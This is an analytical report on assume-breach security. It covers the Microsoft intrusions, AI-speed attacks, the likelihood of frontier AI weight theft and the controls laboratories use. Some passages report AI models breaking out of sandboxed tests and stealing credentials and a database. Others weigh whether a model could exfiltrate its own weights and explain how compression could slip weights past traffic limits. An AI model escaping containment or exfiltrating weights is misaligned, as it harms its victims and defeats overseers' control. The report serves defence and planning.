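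Checking individual requests would not have been enough, because every forged proof carried a genuine signature. The group also did not need to move from machine to machine, because the key opened essentially any mailbox directly. It could reach its target almost immediately, so any defence that began with the first forged login would have started too late. NIST's warning about a compromised policy administrator describes a similar weakness, since even a system that trusts nothing by default has to trust whatever confirms identities.

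The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion. It had paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, and had used three years of experience to write its own alerts. One of them, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", led its analysts to the intruder in mid-June, a month after the first known access. Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June, nine days after the department first saw something odd. The Commerce Department, which had no such licence, learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it had been breached too. It could not examine its past mailbox records because Microsoft had not collected them.

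Both departments were under the same presidential order to adopt zero trust, so they are a useful comparison for federal adoption. The one that had invested in detection found intruders whom Microsoft had missed, which supports the doctrine. But it found them only after they had taken the emails, and the Board heard that few organisations analysed that log in any detail. Buying the log would not have been enough without analysts to study it.

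The Board called the intrusion "preventable" and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It listed several controls that would have stopped the attack, reduced it or revealed it:

- Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It had been replacing such keys by hand, stopped altogether that year after the process was linked to a major outage, and had no alert for keys that were too old.
- A working separation between consumer and business keys would have kept the group out of the government mailboxes.
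- An alarm for logins that did not match Microsoft's own method of issuing them could have exposed the forgeries.
- Other cloud providers already had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack.

Most of these controls belong to assume breach, although the word "preventable" may suggest keeping intruders out. Replacing keys regularly makes sense because someone may already have stolen one. Separating consumer from business keys limits the blast radius of a stolen key, and checking for forgeries is a form of detection. Walton had named rolling secrets as an investment that every company would come to want. Part of Microsoft's failure was not applying its own doctrine to an old consumer system.

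Prevention also failed. In 2021 the same group had entered Microsoft's corporate network through the laptop of an engineer from a newly acquired company. Microsoft had connected the laptop without finding that the group already controlled it. Microsoft thinks this is how the key was lost, but has no direct evidence. It explored 46 hypotheses but lacked the logs it needed, and had still not established how the theft happened when the Board reported. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of it, and left it uncorrected until March 2024. Customers therefore had to assess their risk for six months using a mistaken explanation, although Microsoft's red and blue teams tell each other everything after an exercise.

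The second intrusion began in late November 2023, when a group working for Russia that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an old test account. The account had no multifactor authentication, which requires another proof of identity besides the password, according to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, adds that the account had elevated access to the corporate environment. The group used it to read the email of senior leaders and cybersecurity staff. Microsoft (2024) says it detected the attack on 12 January 2024.

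CPO Magazine reports that Microsoft cut off the access the day after detecting it, but detection had taken six or seven weeks, so the fast containment came too late. Cutting off access also did not stop the group from using the emails it had already stolen, some of which contained secrets. In March, *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (Dissent, 2024) reproduced a statement in which Microsoft said the group was using information from those emails to get into source code repositories and internal systems.

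This incident breaks the doctrine's rules more plainly than the earlier one. Least privilege would have denied a test account any route to executives' email, and requiring a second proof of identity would probably have kept the group out. The Board did not investigate this incident but was troubled that it came only months after the earlier one. Board member Robert Joyce was more encouraging, writing that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to clear out old weaknesses and improve its basic security (Joyce, 2024, in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

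### Limiting breaches or preventing them

*Zero Trust Doesn't Mean Zero Breaches*, from Forrester, the firm where Kindervag coined "zero trust", answers critics who point to such cases. It says the model is meant to limit the damage, detect the intruder and respond, and was never meant to stop every attack. This is a fair description of the doctrine, so a breach alone doesn't prove the doctrine wrong.

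Forrester then offers an earlier Microsoft breach as proof that zero trust works. An attacker had compromised a Microsoft support agent, but the agent "(likely)" had access only to the cases they were handling, so few customers suffered. The attacker was Nobelium, also known as Midnight Blizzard. Least privilege contained the group that time, but it later came back, found an account with far too much access, and read the leadership's email. The two episodes show that least privilege works where an organisation applies it, and that a persistent attacker will look for a place where the organisation has not.

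Supporters can always blame a bad breach on poor implementation, which risks making the doctrine impossible to refute. A more useful test is how often competent organisations manage to implement it. Microsoft has money, expertise and years of practice, yet it still left a 2016 key and a forgotten test account within attackers' reach. Smaller organisations can probably expect gaps too.

The best argument for putting prevention first is that basic preventive measures are often cheap and work before anyone has to notice an intrusion. Kutscher reports that most successful intrusions still come from "fundamental human and systemic failures". Requiring a second proof of identity on every account costs less than watching every account around the clock. Prevention also matters more when the defender cannot undo a loss, as with the fingerprints stolen from the personnel office.

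But prevention has limits. Software exploits began 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, more than any other method, and Kutscher estimates that attackers on average start exploiting a flaw seven days before a patch exists. This kind of prevention also depends on finding every weak account, the same inventory problem that undermines least privilege.

The evidence supports doing the cheap preventive work first and everywhere, then spending heavily on barriers around the few assets whose loss would be worst. The evidence for relying on detection is weaker. Organisations have become better at detecting intruders, but they still seldom seem to meet the time condition against a capable one who wants to stay hidden.

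### Attacks at machine speed

AI makes the time condition harder to meet, because software can attack faster than people can respond. In *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, David Bianco, a researcher at the security company Cisco Talos, argues that an alert arriving an hour after the event is too late if the whole attack takes minutes. He was writing for Splunk, which sells monitoring software, and gives no measurements of such attacks. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often hand their access to another group, and Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A defender who waits a day to look into a minor alert may find the second group already at work.

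That collapse has an ordinary cause. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher does not think 2025 was the year when AI directly caused breaches.

Tests suggest that AI models are becoming capable of taking over networks. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that evaluates frontier models, built a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The result therefore shows that a model can carry out a long attack by itself, but not how quickly it could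 do so against active defenders.

Suppose, though, that an AI system could do in 2 hours what takes a person 20. The pump maker's improved team, which needs 12 hours to detect an intrusion and 4 to contain it, would finish 14 hours late. Even with instant detection, the team would be too slow, because containment alone takes 4 hours. It would have to do both in less than 2 hours total, which leaves little time to wait for an analyst who is asleep or in a meeting.

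Bianco recommends letting software investigate, at least for minor incidents, and authorising some responses in advance, so that people supervise and overrule instead of approving each step. He also recommends decoys, such as fake passwords and servers that no legitimate user would touch. A thorough AI attacker may try them all and so reveal itself sooner than a cautious person would.

Automated responses carry out mistakes as quickly as correct decisions. NIST warns that security software can mistake harmless actions for attacks and attacks for normal work, and that an attacker might trick a software agent into granting access. A company can tolerate a false alarm that isolates its payroll server on payday, but one that shuts down a hospital's records could do more harm than the intruder. The case for automatic containment therefore depends on which systems it would cut off.

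Barriers hold up better against fast intruders, because a rule that blocks every connection between sales laptops and the design server works equally well however fast the intruder moves. Bianco therefore advises organisations to build for containment, assuming that their response will sometimes be too slow. But this protects only the routes that the rules close. An AI system that can try every account and connection with little effort is more likely to find the one that somebody forgot, such as an old test account without two-factor authentication that has a path to the executives' email.

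## Is there good reason to assume that frontier AI weights will be stolen?

The usual standard for judging how well an AI laboratory protects its model weights comes from RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and senior employees of frontier AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level to match each class.

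| Level | Attackers | What RAND claims for the level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyists and people running untargeted mass attacks | Likely stops them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Likely stops most attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Likely stops them |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can run more than 100 times a year | Likely stops most operations |
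| SL5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they give top priority | Could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most |

The most capable states belong in both of the last two rows because SL4 covers their routine operations and SL5 covers the few they care about most. The level a laboratory needs therefore depends partly on how badly a foreign government wants its weights. RAND is less confident at the top of the scale. In 2024 it said that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. But it left out measures that would need new research, so it seems to regard SL5 as a very expensive engineering project that might take years.

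The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Any forecast about such an operation should therefore be quite uncertain.

From Security Level 3 (SL3) upwards, RAND asks defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, perhaps because they are employees or know of a software flaw that nobody else has found. This amounts to assuming that attackers can get in. RAND called planning for the harm after a theft important but left it out of the study.

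When it announced the study, RAND said that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, and the most capable state more than an 80% chance. The estimates are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 protection, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. The 80% is therefore not the chance that a state would steal a frontier model. But each estimate is for a single operation, and a state can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

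### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report and got no immediate comment from either company.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, also makes the claim on the record. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her telling the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories could do a lot more and should be required to. RAND thanked Neuberger among the experts who contributed to the framework, so she is not an entirely independent voice on it. Anthropic replied that it had made significant investments in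 protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. As Gupta reports it, the reply did not dispute the rating.

The best evidence is Anthropic's acknowledgment in August 2026 that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It also said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level of security. Companies rarely gain by understating their security in public, although one that wants government help has some reason to.

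The rating is also roughly what Anthropic had been aiming for. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the security standard the company adopted with Claude Opus 4 as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. The standard covered criminal gangs, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not a state that designs a new attack for one target. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy recommends a higher level, SL4, for the whole industry. As far as is publicly known, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reached that level.

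Outsiders can't check any of this closely. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details of the company's current protections to avoid informing attackers. This is sensible, but it means the public has to rely on what companies and insiders choose to reveal.

### The public record

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review written for governments, there were no known confirmed thefts of frontier weights as of December 2025. Reuters wrote of "few known cases" when it covered letters that Representative Ro Khanna sent on 30 September 2026. The accounts of the Financial Times report in December did not mention any theft.

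The word "few" may refer to leaks. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model that was among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the developer had given the file to selected outsiders, and someone passed it on. Neither leak required a break-in, and the public learned of them because the files appeared online.

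Outsiders breached AI companies in several incidents in 2026. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, in October through flaws in other companies' products. Neither intrusion is known to have reached any weights. These intrusions show that skilled outsiders can get in, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a hostile state could then get past the additional protection around the weights.

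Anthropic was also slow to detect intruders, as Microsoft was in 2023 and 2024. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, and used models including the very capable Mythos Preview outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this access stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped the company off in April. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took weights.

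Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during security tests that should have had no internet access. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the breaches went back as far as April. Anthropic found them in late July, when it audited 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. One of the models took credentials and a database from its victim. Mowshowitz (2026) asks in *Anthropic Risk Report* how sure the company can be that it would notice other misbehaviour by its models. The same doubt applies to whether Anthropic would notice people stealing its weights, although it presumably watches the weights more closely than its test runs.

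### Why a stolen copy might go unnoticed

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a theft would not interrupt the developer's service. A government that stole a model would want to keep quiet, and it could run the model in its own data centres without releasing a product that revealed the theft.

The copying could also be hard to notice. An intruder who copied a one-terabyte file at a steady rate over 122 days, the median time that espionage intrusions went undetected according to Mandiant, would move about 95 kilobytes a second, less than a high-definition video call. Traffic like this is hard to spot across a whole company, but easier to spot on a few closely watched servers. RAND considers the large size of frontier models an advantage for defenders.

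RAND also gives reasons why the public record may understate the problem. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, but it cites a 2017 study of undisclosed software flaws. That study is weak evidence about intruders, and Mandiant's median is better.

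How reassuring the silence is depends on how likely a theft would be to come to light. Suppose someone who knew nothing of the public record would put the chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model at 30%. After learning that there is no confirmed case, they should lower their estimate as follows:

| Chance that a theft would have become public | Revised chance that a theft has happened |
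|---|---|
| 80% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 26% |

The 30% is an arbitrary starting point, but the pattern would be similar from any other. If the interviewed experts are right about state attacks, the last row fits best, and the absence of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. That absence is also not evidence that a theft has happened. A defector, a foreign intelligence source or a prosecution could reveal a theft, so there is some chance that it would come to light. Some officials might also know of a theft that they have kept classified.

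### Trade secrets and distillation

People often cite thefts of other AI secrets as evidence that weight theft is already happening. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking confidential documents about the chips and software behind Google's AI data centres. The case shows that an insider can get valuable AI secrets out of a wealthy and technically capable company. But documents are small files that many engineers need to read, while weights take up terabytes and few people need to copy them. RAND makes a similar point about a model's design, which an engineer could memorise. The case is therefore good evidence of insiders' motives but weaker evidence that they could steal weights.

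Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory about it in September 2026, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists it among the ways people misuse the company's service. Someone distilling a model sends it many questions, often through ordinary customer accounts, and trains their own model on the answers. They get an imitation of the model without entering the developer's network or copying its weights.

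RAND is partly responsible for the confusion between distillation and weight theft, because its study covers "mimicry" of weights as well as theft and includes distillation among its 38 methods of attack. This makes sense in a list of ways others could obtain a model's abilities, but it doesn't help in estimating the likelihood of theft. The two also require different defenses, since securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation and limiting customer accounts doesn't stop someone who has copied the file. Reports of widespread distillation show that competitors want these models, but they also suggest that a competitor who can get a good enough imitation has less reason to risk a break-in.

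### How likely a state is to succeed

The chance of theft by a state can be divided into two parts:

chance of theft = chance of a determined attempt × chance of success given an attempt

Most people who write about the subject expect an attempt. *The Checklist*, an essay on what an AI developer would have to get right, predicts that the weights of the first transformative AI systems will be among the world's most sought-after resources. History also suggests that states are willing to attempt this kind of theft. Researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, have catalogued more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024, or about ten a year. The catalogue excludes failed attempts because they are not severe incidents, so it does not show how often attempts fail.

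*The Checklist* concludes that developers will need to withstand all but the most sophisticated state attacks, which is roughly SL4. A reader replied that this bar is too low, because if the weights will be as valuable as the essay predicts, a leading state would make stealing them a top priority, and SL4 is not meant to stop top-priority operations. The objection seems right for the powerful systems the essay predicts. It applies less clearly to today's models, because a state that expects to build or distil something similar within a year may prefer to use its best hackers elsewhere.

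Estimates of whether weight theft would succeed mostly describe what good security would achieve. In an online debate about RAND's security levels, one participant defined "state-proof" security as an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years, and thought SL5 roughly met that definition. Another replied that no measures, including those RAND describes, could provide 80% protection against such an effort for two years, and that the only reliable defence was not to build the model.

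Much of this disagreement comes from different readings of "top priority." The sceptic took it to mean one of the Chinese state's three highest priorities, as important as keeping the government in power and more important than gaining control of Taiwan. A government that cared that much could use bribery, blackmail and long-planned infiltration, with little regard for cost or exposure. If the phrase means one of an intelligence service's top three projects, resisting that service for two years is hard but not obviously hopeless. Rosen is closer to this view. She believes stronger protection is possible, but that the companies would need classified threat assessments and specialised help from the US government, and that the measures could slow their work.

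Governments would need to plan for theft even if laboratories met the optimistic target of SL5. If a laboratory has an 80 to 90% chance of keeping its weights secure through each two-year period, its chance of losing them over five years is about 23 to 43% (1 − 0.9^2.5 to 1 − 0.8^2.5). With two equally protected laboratories, the chance that at least one loses its weights within two years is 19 to 36%. These figures assume that attackers never let up and that each period and laboratory is independent.

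The laboratories are not at SL5, so an attempt is presumably more likely to succeed now. It remains uncertain whether anyone is making a determined attempt. With a 70% chance of an attempt in the next two years and a 60% chance that it succeeds, the chance of theft is 42%. If both figures are 30%, it is 9%. Public evidence does not rule out either estimate, and intelligence agency staff are best placed to choose between them.

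### A forecast or a planning case

A leading state could probably steal the weights of a laboratory at SL3 if it tried hard enough, because SL3 is not meant to stop such an attacker, and Anthropic concedes the point. It is plausible that a state will do so within five years, though predicting it within one year is speculative. There is no public evidence that it has already happened.

Theft of frontier AI weights is best treated as a planning case, which governments and companies prepare for without claiming it will happen. It meets the test for a design rule because the possible damage is large, the chance of theft is well above negligible, and some preparation costs far less than the damage it might prevent.

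The case for planning as if weights will be stolen is stronger for some models than for others. A deployed model must stay online, so its developer can't isolate it completely. Some developers also let customers run models on the customers' own premises, which puts copies where the developer has less control. It is reasonable to expect that a determined state could obtain one of these models over several years. But that state can already buy access to most of their abilities, and the models lose value as newer ones appear.

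A foreign government can't buy access to a developer's internal models, so it has more reason to steal them than released ones. Anthropic has an internal model it calls Model 2, which Mowshowitz reports is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable named models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. An internal model is in principle easier to protect, because it has no customers and its developer could keep it off the internet, but a laboratory that uses it for daily research has to connect it to other systems.

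A model might also copy out its own weights. In February 2026 Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could send its weights to an outside server, where they might be easier to steal. It thought a successful attempt would be difficult to hide and judged that the model had no consistent goal that would lead it to try. But it rated its weight-specific security measures as only "weak" protection against this, and relied more on monitoring the model. In his commentary on the August risk report, Mowshowitz was not convinced that the company could reliably prevent future models from escaping this way.

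A government can reasonably plan as though a rival state will have copies of deployed models within a few years. It should also prepare for theft of the best internal models, but prevention deserves more of the money there, because their theft would do the most harm and laboratories can still isolate them.

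## What does the practice require of an AI laboratory?

Suppose an intruder has taken over an engineer's laptop at an AI laboratory and can log in to the internal network as that engineer. To steal a model, the intruder still has to find a copy of the weights, get permission to read it, and move it out without being stopped. A laboratory that assumes a breach puts obstacles at each of these steps. It has an advantage over the pump maker, whose engineers had to open the drawings to do their jobs, because very few people who work with a model need to see its weights.

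### Obstacles on the way to the weights

The cheapest measure is to keep fewer copies of the model weights. In *Security*, a conference talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that laboratories sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. If a laboratory keeps copies in 20 separately guarded places, and each has an independent 1% chance of having its copy stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 18%. With five places it is about 5%. A company that serves millions of customers needs the weights on many machines, but identical machines behind the same barriers count roughly as one place, so the aim is to reduce the number of different ways in.

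With two-person approval, a single stolen login is not enough to get access to a model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who wants access must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An intruder on an engineer's laptop would therefore also need the key and a colleague's cooperation. These requirements also make requests rare enough for the security team to review each one.

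Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights leaves two gaps. First, an intruder who holds two accounts can approve their own request, and a busy colleague may approve one out of habit. Second, the servers that answer customers load the weights automatically, without approval, so an intruder who can change the software on those servers avoids the approval step. Anthropic therefore requires extra review and cryptographic signatures for some changes to the code around its weights and security systems.

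A narrow interface limits what even an approved user can do. RAND reasons that people use weights constantly but seldom need to read the whole file freely, so a laboratory can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying. A researcher testing a model sends it a question and gets an answer. One who wants to measure something inside the model could send a small program to run next to the weights and get back a summary. Anthropic's (2026) record of policy changes includes plans from October 2024 for research tools that give no direct access to weights. The interface has no command that returns the file, but a researcher's program could still return the weights a little at a time, so the interface also has to limit the size of its replies.

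Encryption protects a file in storage and in transit, but a processor ordinarily has to decrypt the file to use it, and an intruder with full control of the machine can read it then. Confidential computing closes much of this gap with hardware that keeps the data unreadable to the rest of the machine, including its administrator, and can prove which software is running before it receives the key. It does not protect against flaws in the approved software, and the laboratory has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

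Confidential computing for AI is still largely a plan. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's tasks and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories. This is a reason for caution about the paper's support for more assessments, but matters less for its support for hardware. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a study of confidential computing for all its model development as a candidate project (*Previous goals*, 2026), but the two projects it had under way by April were different.

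Segmentation at a laboratory should separate research from serving. Servers that answer customers must be reachable from the internet, so they should hold only models that customers can already use. An intruder who breaks in through them then cannot reach unreleased models. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, argues that companies should apply stronger security to risky internal models first. These include versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing, and versions deliberately trained to misbehave. The essay proposes a minimum of roughly SL4 for these models, a level meant to stop most state operations.

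Starting with a small group of machines makes sense because it is easier to lock down than a whole company. But the laboratory first has to know which models it has. The essay warns that some internal variants may never be evaluated for risk because nobody intends to release them. Microsoft's forgotten test account was a similar oversight.

A laboratory needs alarms as well as obstacles. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights as an alarm, since no employee has a reason to open them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes break-ins by Claude models that year, so a laboratory has to count its own AI agents among the possible insider threats.

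### How much data may leave

If all these obstacles fail, the intruder can read the weights and has to get them out. A limit on outbound traffic buys time here, because the file is so large:

days needed to copy = size of the copy ÷ unnoticed traffic per day

A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). An intruder who can send out 100 GB a day unnoticed needs ten days to copy them. Mandiant's median time to detection is 14 days, so a laboratory with ordinary detection would usually be too late. If the laboratory limits unnoticed traffic to 50 GB a day, the copy takes 20 days, and detection on day 14 leaves six days to contain the intruder.

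This assumes that the thief copies the file unchanged. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief willing to use some computing power to restore the model afterwards could shrink it 16-fold with little loss of ability, and perhaps 100-fold. They measured this against weights stored at two bytes each. A trillion such weights take up 2 TB, which would shrink to 125 GB or 20 GB, an 8-fold or 50-fold reduction from the 1 TB file in the example.

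The third column of the table is based on an assumed 5% chance that the security team notices the theft on each day it continues. The last column gives the limit on unnoticed traffic that would stretch the copying to 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage.

| What the thief copies | Days at 100 GB a day | Chance of noticing in time | Limit for a 122-day copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file, 1 TB | 10 | 40% | 8.2 GB a day |
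| 16-fold compression, 125 GB | 1.25 | 6% | 1 GB a day |
| 100-fold compression, 20 GB | 0.2 (about 5 hours) | 1% | 0.16 GB a day |

A limit that looks adequate for the whole file gives almost no protection against theft of a compressed copy. The laboratory should therefore set its limit by dividing the size of the smallest copy still worth stealing by the time it realistically needs to detect and remove an intruder. Half of espionage intrusions last longer than 122 days, so a cautious laboratory would set its limit below those in the last column.

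It is uncertain how small a copy of a model can be and still be useful. The 16-fold result comes from a model with 1.5 billion weights, though the paper's figures put the compression nearer 14-fold. That model's score on a standard knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with 7 billion weights did much worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% after about 10-fold compression, though Brown and colleagues put only a twentieth as much training into restoring it. The 100-fold figure rests partly on a 70-billion-weight model whose weights stayed close to their original values even at 160-fold compression, but the researchers did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked.

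Larger models seemed easier to compress, and frontier models are much larger than the ones tested. For a trillion-weight model, 125 GB is a sensible planning figure. The 20 GB figure is speculative, but a laboratory should allow for it where it easily can. Brown and colleagues tried training a model to resist compression, but this made the compressed copy only 3 to 10% more costly, so a laboratory can't rely on this defense.

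Limiting a public service to 1 GB a day is much harder. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives about ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes. With 100 million users, that is 3 TB a day, three times the size of the whole model. A ceiling on total traffic therefore cannot stop the theft, and to keep it under 1 GB a day the laboratory would have to notice when about 0.03% of its output was unaccounted for. If each user also receives one image a day, traffic grows about 50-fold. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from the machines that add images and sound to the final output, so that the language model servers need to send out only text.

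Limits work better for an internal model. Suppose 2,000 employees use it and each receives 100 times as much text as an ordinary customer, for a total of 6 GB a day. If the limit is set at that level, an intruder who took the entire allowance would still need about three weeks to remove 125 GB. That would also stop everyone else's work, so someone would probably notice.

Anthropic had put what it called preliminary outbound limits in place by May 2025. It expected eventually to make them low enough that stealing weights undetected would be very difficult "even if an attacker has compromised our systems significantly otherwise". This applies the assume-breach premise to a model. The company has not published its limit, and doing so would help a thief plan. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic enforces the limit in its network, while SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. An intruder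 who gained control of the network could raise a limit enforced there.

Outbound limits do not stop someone from carrying the file out on a portable drive. That risk depends on locks, guards and searches, and on how much the laboratory trusts the people who can enter the server room.

### Preparing for a stolen copy

None of these controls helps once an outsider has the weights. A laboratory that assumes such a loss needs to be able to recognise its model when others use it, know whom to tell, and decide in advance what it would change in response.

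A hidden mark in the weights could help a laboratory recognize a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues embedded a short code in one part of a small model that recorded when and where that copy was made. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after some further training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. If each location held a differently marked copy, the laboratory could use a recovered file to tell which copy was stolen and roughly when, which would help it find how the thief got in.

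The laboratory can read the mark only if it has a copy of the file, though. Anyone can download a model that has leaked publicly, as Meta's did, but a government would keep a stolen file to itself. If a rival's public service gives suspiciously similar answers, the rival may have distilled the model instead of stealing it. The laboratory may therefore have to act on a tip from an intelligence agency or on circumstantial evidence.

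Anthropic has built a related tool, which it calls inference verification. According to the company's safety roadmap, as updated in October 2026, the prototype runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights, a goal the company had set in the spring (Anthropic, 2026). The tool is meant to detect tampering with Anthropic's own models and cannot detect a copy running elsewhere.

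The laboratory would need to tell its government, the cloud companies that host its models, and other laboratories that might have the same weakness about a breach. Its legal duty to report depends on what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended counting any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights. The broader definition is better for this purpose, because a warning is most useful before anyone gets hurt.

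A laboratory should also settle beforehand how sure it must be before it calls anyone. Suppose an early warning would prevent 100 units of harm if the theft is real, and a false alarm would cost 5. With probability *p* that the theft is real, the laboratory should give the warning if

100*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or *p* > about 4.8%

The numbers are invented, but the threshold is low whenever a theft would do much more harm than a false alarm. Staff are likely to want far more certainty during an incident, partly because a public mistake would embarrass them. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked systems for sharing incident reports second in importance among the field's tasks, and common response plans third in cost-effectiveness. Both rankings suggest that existing arrangements are inadequate.

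A theft would also weaken the laboratory's safeguards. As Thiergart notes, a thief can undo the safety training in a stolen model. The filters on the laboratory's service would still restrict its other customers, so removing them would increase the harm. But the thief could use the stolen model to look for ways to trick the service, trying as often as they liked without the laboratory seeing.

Anthropic guards Claude with separate AI models, called classifiers, that check questions and answers. The classifiers need the same protection as Claude, because a thief who stole both could practice attacks on the whole system, and Anthropic would have to replace the classifiers. A breach plan should also cover unreleased models. If a hostile government has stolen one, the laboratory may want to give trusted defenders access to it earlier than planned, while still withholding it from the public.

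Theft drills could test all of this at little cost, much as Microsoft's tabletop exercises did for intrusions. In one drill, staff might learn from an outsider that a file offered online contains the laboratory's mark. They would have to find out which copy it came from and whether data was still leaving, and know who could shut down the affected servers. In a harder drill, their only evidence would be a foreign model whose answers resembled those of the laboratory's own model. Organizers could measure how many hours passed before someone called the government, and how many people thought somebody else was responsible for the call.

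Drills should also test detection, because a fast response helps little if it starts late. The Next Web reported that the contractors who misused Anthropic's models had access for several weeks. That is long enough to copy a 1 TB file at 100 GB a day.

Laboratories have published much less about handling a theft than about preventing a break-in. Anthropic has outlined its controls, says it runs simulated attacks, and has made its proposal on reporting. No frontier developer appears to have published a theft drill, a list of whom it would notify, or a plan for its releases after a theft. Developers may have these privately. Laboratories have good reason to keep outbound limits secret, but it's hard to see how a thief would benefit from knowing which agency a laboratory intends to call.

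### What the laboratories have promised

The most detailed public promise on keeping intruders from model weights is Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which the company introduced in May 2025 with more than 100 new security controls. The standard covers "basic" insiders, who lack access to the systems that process weights. It excludes states that target the company specifically and "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic counts anyone who has that access or can request it as sophisticated, however unskilled, so the standard leaves out the employees who could steal the weights most easily.

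Anthropic widened this exclusion in the same month it adopted the standard. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company called the change a minor revision, but the new text excludes every employee with access to weights. Two-person approval and expiring permissions still restrict those employees, but Anthropic does not claim that these controls would be enough to stop them from copying the weights.

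Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a higher goal for the industry than for the company. It recommends security roughly at SL4 for models that could greatly help create new biological weapons or automate AI research. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends controls on every insider, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, log and monitor its critical development work, and research stronger security. The company says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of AI development.

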